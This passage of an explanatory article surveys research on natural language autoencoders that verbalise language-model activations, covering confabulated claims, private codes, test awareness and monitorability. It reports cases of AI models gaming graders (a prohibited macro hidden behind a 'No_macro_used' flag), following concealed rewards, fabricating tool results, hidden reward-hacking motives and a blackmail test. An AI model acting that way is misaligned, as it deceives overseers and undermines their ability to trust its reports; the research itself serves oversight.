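| (4, 0) | (3, 0) | 1 | 5 |
| (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 2 | 5 |
| Average | | 1.5 | 5 |

The FVE is 1 − 1.5/5 = 0.7. Perfect reconstructions would give 1, and reconstructions no better than predicting the mean would give 0. In the real experiments, the FVE was usually about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

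An FVE of 0.7 means that reconstructing activations from their descriptions gives 70% less error than predicting the mean every time. It doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true. The unexplained 30% of the variance could also include the information a researcher most wants.

A rising FVE doesn't guarantee more useful descriptions either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained verbalizers for the open model Qwen3-8B. Scores on all their tests improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at indicating how the model had solved a mathematics problem and when a text had been written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training may replace such information with details more useful for reconstructing the activation.

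### Editing the description

If a description captures something that the target uses, changing the description should make it possible to change the target's behaviour in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with the couplet about the carrot, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned its rhyme in advance. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line, which ends in "grab it", and took its activation at the line break. The verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor and calculated

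edit direction = reconstruction from the edited text − reconstruction from the original text.

The researchers scaled this direction and added it to Opus 4.6's activation at the line break. When the scale was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it did work on Haiku at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

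The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the push may just have made the model more likely to say that word. Another experiment avoided this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt (the developer's instructions) gave a reward for even ones. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's descriptions and added the resulting direction at a single token of the system prompt. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often, and adding random directions had less effect. The edit didn't supply the answer, so the direction must have affected how the model chose between odd and even.

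However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public API. Šekrst and Geld add that the direction might act like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised, in which case the experiment doesn't show that the original state was a belief about rewards. A similar doubt applies to the couplet, because pushing the model toward "mouse" might have worked even if the model hadn't planned a rhyme.

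### A mistake in the training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka in an English message, and the model answered in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian even at positions before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The researchers examined five such conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model would later use, well before the switch, and they hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

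The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the user's "real" native language, so the researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. Removing them and retraining the model would be a stronger test of whether they caused the problem. But the prompts gave little reason to guess Russian, so this case is good evidence that the descriptions depended on the model's state and not only on what such a conversation usually contains.

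In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect the output, supported this account. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers interpreted these mentions as the model registering the mismatch, not as evidence that it had planned to deceive.

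Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions can contain information that the target model doesn't use well when asked about it. Qwen3-8B had to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English. It did better with the verbalizer's descriptions than with the text for almost every wording of the question. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a similar test on a stronger model would need less obvious facts.

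### Does the model represent that it is in a test?

Developers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a safety test. In one test, Opus 4.6 is given information that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one conversation, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail the engineer or mention being tested, but the verbalizer produced the text "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

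Nobody can check directly whether Opus 4.6 represented the scenario as a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make this more or less likely and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They chose 50 random tokens from each conversation and had another model check the description of each for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test. If at least one description showed such signs, they counted the conversation as test-aware.

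According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions of the model's activations showed awareness of being tested on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in 16% of conversations from a test of destructive coding, but in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The model itself never mentioned being tested in the destructive coding test. On internal programming work, the descriptions showed this awareness in two of 50 conversations (4%), both about designing tests.

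In another experiment, the researchers pushed Opus 4.6's activations toward or away from a pattern associated with being tested. In all six tests they examined, pushing toward the pattern increased the awareness of being tested expressed in the descriptions, and pushing away decreased it.

They also rewrote test questions to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Across 11 tests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

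Together, these results show that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this could be an artificial style or a familiar question format rather than a belief about being tested.

The percentages also depend on how the researchers count. If each description had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5% of conversations with 50 descriptions would contain at least one such mistake. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, partly because the 50 random tokens may not include the sentence that expresses it. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a sentence didn't mention awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

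### Themes, details and false claims

Verbalizers often produce false claims about the target's input text. For the line about the carrot, one description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract checkable claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the input text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that stayed roughly constant throughout training.

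Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description correctly identified the subject but also named a source that the text didn't mention. Most false claims were at least related to the text in this way.

The researchers also compared descriptions from the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. But neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, so the verbalizer can repeat a mistake at several positions, and ten matching descriptions are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be.

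The reconstructor helped only slightly in finding errors. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual mistakes.

Training can reduce false claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded claims that matched the text or its likely continuation and penalised claims that didn't. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate. But when the researchers used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which made them less likely to be wrong.

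Their judge ignored claims about the target's inner state because it couldn't check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results on themes, details and repetition also concern only claims about the text. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro that its instructions prohibited and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The verbalizer described this as an attempt to mislead whoever graded the work. Readers can find the macro and the variable in the transcript, but they can't use it to confirm that this was the motive.

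### Whose report is it?

A second model, the verbalizer, writes the description, and the target may never have answered a question about its own state. Anthropic says the method turns "Claude's thoughts into text", which makes the description sound like Claude's own report. In the blackmail test, the verbalizer described a constructed scenario, but the target didn't mention being tested. The description also doesn't meet Lindsey's internality condition, because the information reaches the words through the verbalizer and not through the target's own processing.

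It makes more sense to attribute the description to the verbalizer, which interprets the target's activation somewhat as a radiologist interprets a scan. Šekrst and Geld compare this to the philosopher Peter Carruthers's view that people learn what they themselves believe by interpreting themselves much as they interpret others. The verbalizer, however, interprets from outside and has only one stored activation to go on. Šekrst and Geld also draw on Daniel Dennett, who treats what people say about their minds as evidence of what they believe about their minds, but leaves open whether those beliefs are true. By the same reasoning, a description is evidence of how the verbalizer interprets the activation.

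A researcher can also use the verbalizer as a measuring instrument, but because it is itself a language model, it can add things that the activation doesn't contain. Under Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, the verbalizer's internal states might still have the function of carrying information about activations, since training selects them for helping to restore those activations. That function would include distinguishing one activation from another, but not necessarily explaining what an activation does in the target model.

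The verbalizer's own knowledge can be hard to separate from the target's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an AI auditor could discover the hidden motive of a Haiku 3.5 model. The model had learned from invented documents, including a fictional Oxford study, that the systems scoring its answers had certain biases, and had then learned to exploit those biases. The auditor found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without one. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions named the fictional study, which didn't appear in its training data. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the target model, so it may have recalled the study from its own parameters after only a hint from the activation.

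That explanation is much less likely when the verbalizer comes from a model that never learned the secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a test on models that had learned to conceal a word. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to a verbalizer. They recovered the secret word this way for most of the models.

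## Checking whether the translation describes the activation

In the earlier Patchscopes example, the model that wrote "Paris" after receiving the activation for "France" may have worked out the capital itself. Its answer would then be true of France but a poor description of what the target model had represented.

### Answering from the text alone

Several tests of verbalizers have used questions of this kind, such as which currency a country uses. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) checked whether answering such questions requires activations at all. They had an ordinary copy of the model answer six sets of questions using only the text that the target had read. The questions covered subjects such as which sport an athlete plays, who makes a product and which constellation a star is in. The table compares the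 copy's average accuracy with that of Patchscopes and of a verbalizer trained on LatentQA's data.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LatentQA verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes did worst even though it had many attempts at each question. The researchers inserted the activation at every layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted the question as correct if any output contained the right answer.

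A tie doesn't prove that the LatentQA verbalizer ignored the activations. On Llama, it did better than the text-only model on athletes' sports and playing positions. But a model can answer these questions without activations, so a high score can't show that a verbalizer has found anything in the activations beyond what is in the text. The chest X-ray benchmark had the same weakness, because a text-only model could pass it.

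The activations also contain enough of the text for a verbalizer to work this way. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the target's input from all the activations in one layer, then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model, whose average accuracy was again 0.64. A verbalizer might similarly recover the text internally and then answer from its own knowledge.

### When the two models know different things

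To find out whether a verbalizer describes the target's knowledge or its own, researchers need a target and a verbalizer trained on different information. Li and colleagues invented people with attributes such as home countries, favourite foods and sports, and fine-tuned the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them. The verbalizer never received this material.

In one version, the details fitted the stereotypes associated with each name, and the LatentQA verbalizer gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so its answers evidently came from the names. In another version, both the names and the details were made up, and neither method gave any correct answers, although the target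 had learned the facts.

The researchers also tried the reverse, training the verbalizer on made-up facts that the target hadn't learned. A verbalizer that described only what the target had learned should have done no better than chance. The LatentQA verbalizer was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Luck may explain some of this, because each question had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes had many attempts, but it is a less plausible explanation for the LatentQA verbalizer's 45% on favourite foods. That verbalizer probably identified the name from the activations and supplied the food from its own training.

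The complete failure on made-up facts is harder to interpret, because the activations may not have contained the facts in a readable form. In a related test with fewer possible answers, even a probe trained on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. Verbalizers have also described things they never learned, such as the secret words in the activation oracle experiments. A secret word affects much of what the target writes, so it may be far more prominent in the activations than one person's favourite food.

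### What reconstruction rewards

Anthropic considers a natural language autoencoder's description good if the original activation can be accurately reconstructed from it. This test compares the reconstructed activation with the original, but doesn't check whether the sentences in the description are true. A false sentence doesn't make the reconstruction less accurate if the reconstructor produces the same activation with or without it.

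A false sentence can even improve the reconstruction. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which the target's input gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer's description gave his name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but the surnames resemble "Grizzell", perhaps closely enough to improve the reconstruction.

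Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Suppose someone alters a verbalizer so that it writes "penalty" wherever it would have written "reward", and the other way round, and alters the reconstructor so that it swaps the words back before reading. If V is the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ the swap, then

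(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V.

The swap and its reversal cancel out, so every reconstruction and every score stays the same. But a person who reads the descriptions will now believe the opposite of what they would have believed.

The proof shows only that such a wholesale swap is possible, and the penalty that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put on changes in the verbalizer's wording makes it unlikely. But *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports something similar in practice. After a warm start on entirely implausible statements, an autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as the standard version did, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. According to Denamganaï, it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the standard version. Even for the standard version, a judge found only 7.6% of the claims plausible.

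A verbalizer can also get much of its score by repeating what the target has just read. In one experiment, Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbalizer activations from 12 consecutive tokens instead of one. Its descriptions then repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, and no description, explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for this autoencoder.

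### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested which claims in a description affect the reconstruction. The test uses the score

score = (similarity − chance) ÷ (1 − chance),

where similarity is the cosine similarity between the reconstructed and original activations, and chance is its average for mismatched pairs. Another language model changes one claim to a false alternative and leaves the rest of the description alone. The reconstructor then reads both versions:

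drop = score of the original description − score of the changed description.

If the drop exceeds a threshold, the reconstruction depends on that claim. Dingeto calls such a claim "grounded", but "reconstruction-dependent" is clearer. Grounding in the causal sense requires the description to change when the activation changes. Dingeto's test changes the description and measures the effect on the reconstruction. A verbalizer might write "Korean" because of something in the activation even if the reconstructor hardly uses the word.

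The audit covered 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a publicly released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions had an average reconstruction score of 0.84, but the reconstruction depended on only 2.1% of the claims at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

Dingeto calls the figure of about 2% a lower bound, because the reconstruction doesn't respond strongly to everything the activation contains. In one control, where a topic was known to be in the activation, a reconstruction-based test recovered it only 28% of the time. If the audit missed claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7.5%, which is still low. The result also depends on the quality of the edits, since an earlier editing model often rewrote the surrounding text and made reconstruction dependence look roughly seven times as common.

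The score seems to depend mainly on the descriptions' general subject. Paraphrasing the descriptions lowered it only from 0.84 to 0.75, while masking their content words lowered it to 0.04. Many of the specific facts may not have been in the activation, since probes recovered them about a third as accurately as the general subject. If they weren't, a verbalizer that writes specific names and places must get them from somewhere else.

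### Private codes

Claims from ordinary web text are hard to check against an activation because nobody knows exactly what the activation contains. Dingeto therefore trained small models on stories made from templates. Each story had a character, a place and an object, then an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation after the object but before the activity, so it could contain information about the first three details but not the last two.

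Suppose that in one of these stories Tom is in a harbour with a lantern, but the verbalizer writes, "A story about Tom in a library, who finally finds a feather." The description scores 0.90. The story and the numbers in this example are invented.

| Claim | True? | Changed to | New score | Drop | Drop with an independent reconstructor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | Yes | Ben | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
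| Library | No, it was a harbour | Bakery | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Feather | No, it was a coin | Button | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

"Tom" is true, and the reconstruction depends on it. "Feather" is invented, since the activation came before the ending, but it doesn't hurt the score because the reconstructor has learned to ignore this part. "Library" is false, yet changing it makes the reconstruction worse. The verbalizer and the reconstructor may have learned to use "library" for something that is in the activation, such as the harbour. Dingeto calls false wording like this a private code if it helps only the reconstructor trained with that verbalizer.

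The last column shows a test of this with an independent reconstructor that was never trained on this verbalizer's output. For this reconstructor, "library" has its ordinary meaning, so "library" and "bakery" are equally wrong and swapping them makes almost no difference. Changing "Tom" still makes a difference, so the swap's small effect is not just because this reconstructor is worse overall.

Private codes appeared in all five of Dingeto's standard training runs. Switching to the independent reconstructor lowered the share of claims on which the reconstruction depended from 53–89% to 8–23% for the details that carried a code. One code used a detail that came after the activation. The verbalizer couldn't have known that detail, so the word must have been carrying other information.

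It is less clear how common such codes are in full-sized autoencoders. Denamganaï tested this by giving the reconstructors from a Qwen autoencoder and a Gemma autoencoder each other's descriptions and measuring how well each could pick out a true statement about the conversation. Qwen's reconstructor had no advantage on Qwen's descriptions. Gemma's had a 12 percentage point advantage on Gemma's descriptions, but did worse than Qwen's when the true statements were paraphrased. Together with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that descriptions survive paraphrase and translation, this suggests that private codes are a smaller problem in these models than in Dingeto's.

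### Identifying a state and explaining it

Even without private codes, a description may identify the right activation without explaining what it does. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description of a state that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", followed by the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone might be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. Deleting the claim about bad news, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that it changed the reconstructed activation.

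They contrast this with an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, replacing it should not have changed the answer. A description that mentioned "the Lone Star State" could identify the same activation, but a reader couldn't learn from it how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

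Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results fit this argument. When they deleted a false claim from a description, the reconstruction worsened more if the claim was related to the text than if it was unrelated. A score that measures closeness to the activation should behave this way, because a nearly correct claim moves the reconstruction roughly toward the activation.

The editing experiments seem to be a counterexample. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations produced a direction that made the model choose odd numbers instead of even ones. The word "reward" was part of an explanation of the model's choice, and it clearly affected the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld reply that such a word's effect on the score depends only on where it moves the activation. The evidence that the word described something relevant came from the model's behaviour after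 the edit.

They are right about where the evidence came from, but they go too far in concluding that the score is "completely insensitive" to the explanatory part of a description. A true explanation can get a better score than a false one by bringing the reconstruction closer to the original activation, but we can't tell from the score alone when this has happened.

Editing the description can provide the missing evidence. Šekrst and Geld suggest changing one explanatory claim and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the target's activation and check whether the target behaves as the claim predicts. The experiment with odd and even numbers passes this test, although the added direction may have worked like a new instruction. Researchers could check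 this by adding the same direction when the prompt offers no reward. If the model still favored odd numbers, the direction would probably be supplying an instruction instead of altering something the model already represented.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to confirm what a description suggests by another method. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice helps least with the most important claims. Researchers can look for mistranslated training examples, but they often have no independent way to check whether a model has a hidden goal. Šekrst and Geld therefore want developers to report claims about a state's purpose separately from claims that only identify the state, and to publish the verbalizer's error rate on claims that can be checked. That rate would be a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims about motives, which nobody can check against the text.

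### Recognising a conversation but missing its details

A person monitoring a model needs to be able to reject a plausible but false account of what the model was doing. Denamganaï points out that autoencoder training never rewards descriptions that make this possible, because it compares each reconstruction with one activation and never tests whether the description rules out an alternative.

Denamganaï tested the difference on about 95 real conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true statements and then up to eight false versions of each, which differed in one or two claims, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark". A judge had to pick the true version using only the verbalizer's description. Because the wording of the options could give the answer away, Denamganaï also gave the judge a description of some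 other conversation and measured

gain = (accuracy with the right description − accuracy with a wrong one) ÷ (1 − accuracy with a wrong one).

Accuracy is the share of false versions that the judge ranks below the true one, with ties counted as half. For Qwen, accuracy was 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with a wrong one, a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12%. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. When the judge read the conversation itself, the gain was between 92% and 100%.

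The descriptions were much more useful for identifying the conversation. When the false options were true statements about other conversations, the judge's accuracy with Qwen's descriptions rose to 0.857. A description may therefore show that a conversation was about intellectual property without showing whether the user asked about trademarks or copyright.

Nobody needs a verbalizer for facts like these, because the conversation is available and already contains them. Verbalizers would be more useful for facts about the model's processing that the conversation doesn't settle. Denamganaï therefore tested whether a description could show that a hint, such as a professor's opinion, had caused Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question. In some cases the hint changed the answer, and in others it named the option Qwen would have chosen anyway. The transcripts look the same in both cases, with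 a hint followed by the option it names.

A linear probe could find information in the activation about whether the hint had changed the answer. Monitors that read the verbalizer's descriptions gained no more than 8%, and the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

Bazzani and Mossing had a similar result with Qwen3-8B. They gave the model 30 questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to test whether it had caused the mistake. After the first 100 steps of autoencoder training, the descriptions became no more informative about whether the square was the cause. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's probe suggests that the information can be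 present without appearing in the description, though the two studies used different models and took activations from different places.

### Changing how the verbalizer learns

Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that better reconstruction came with more unsupported claims. This is a worse result than that of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who found that the share of false claims stayed roughly constant. Lek and colleagues' descriptions also became more useful, in that a judge could use them to tell apart two closely related source texts.

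According to Lek and colleagues, one problem is that the usual reward gives no credit for some true information. Suppose an activation has two numbers and is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" correctly rules out the last two. If the reconstructor then guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess would give errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. No other guess of the same length does better, so the verbalizer gets no extra reward for halving the possibilities.

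Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise:

noisy activation = a × activation + b × random noise.

If the noisy copy lies midway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reconstructor can't determine which is right from the copy alone. The description "horizontal" rules out (0, 1), so the reconstructor makes a smaller error and the verbalizer receives a higher reward. Summed over all noise levels, the advantage is about log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the information gained by halving the possibilities.

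The table shows the share of claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support.

| Target model | Standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the source text, and they contained fewer contradictions, repetitions and unfinished sentences. Flow-NLA mostly prevented the increase in unsupported claims that standard training causes, but well over half the claims were still unsupported. The new reward gives the verbalizer credit for more kinds of information about the activation, but it still doesn't require any claim to be true.

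Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a weighted combination of activations from earlier in the text. They ended its training with the short period of training on factual accuracy described earlier. This version did better than the standard one on most of their tests. The extra layers helped it find some secret words that were easier to read from early layers. But it was no better at showing whether a hint had misled the model or at revealing a blogger's age.

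They also tested whether descriptions could reveal a fabrication. They asked Qwen3-8B to look up a record with a broken tool and kept the cases in which it invented the result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". On transcripts without a fabrication, the test raised a false alarm only about 1% of the time. Averaging the activations across the invented passage made such phrases more common, although it made secret words harder to find, because those were prominent at only one point. Checking long transcripts would take much less computation with averaging, but researchers would have to know roughly how long a stretch of text the problem affects.

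### Training the target to be readable

Dingeto first tried rewarding a verbalizer for claims on which the reconstruction depended. The reward rose because the verbalizer learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, while the audit of individual claims showed no improvement. Dingeto then trained the target model instead, using a method called RECAP. While the target learns to predict text, small linear classifiers learn to read chosen facts from its activations, and the target's training minimises

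loss = error in predicting text + w × error of the classifiers,

where w sets the importance of keeping the facts readable. The classifiers learn from known facts about the text, so a private code between a verbalizer and a reconstructor can't satisfy them.

This worked almost perfectly with the template stories. New verbalizers described the character, place and object correctly nearly every time, no private codes appeared in any of the five main runs, and the target's error in predicting text rose by only 0.001 nats. The verbalizers still invented endings, which the activation couldn't contain, but the reconstruction no longer depended on those endings.

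The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small model pre-trained on ordinary text. Dingeto chose 64 common words and trained the model to keep track of which ones had appeared recently. When a verbalizer named one of these words, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 6% for a model without this training. Independent probes did much better than the verbalizer, so the information was in the activation, but the description included only part of it.

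The probes could therefore check the verbalizer, distinguishing its true claims from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.965 in the RECAP model, compared with 0.823 in the ordinary model. Dingeto also simulated an adversary who replaced a true word in the description with a false one, chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. Choosing the word this way removed about 87% of the penalty that a random false word would have received. The probes still detected the false words in the RECAP model, with an AUROC of 0.95, but did no better than chance in the ordinary one.

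This protection covers only the facts that someone chose in advance. For the next 64 most common words, the probes worked no better in the RECAP model than in the ordinary one. Most of the improvement in readability also disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. Even a readable fact can have little effect on what the model does. When Dingeto altered the activation that contained the chosen words, the model's behaviour barely changed, so a description that correctly names those words may explain little about why the model acted as it did.
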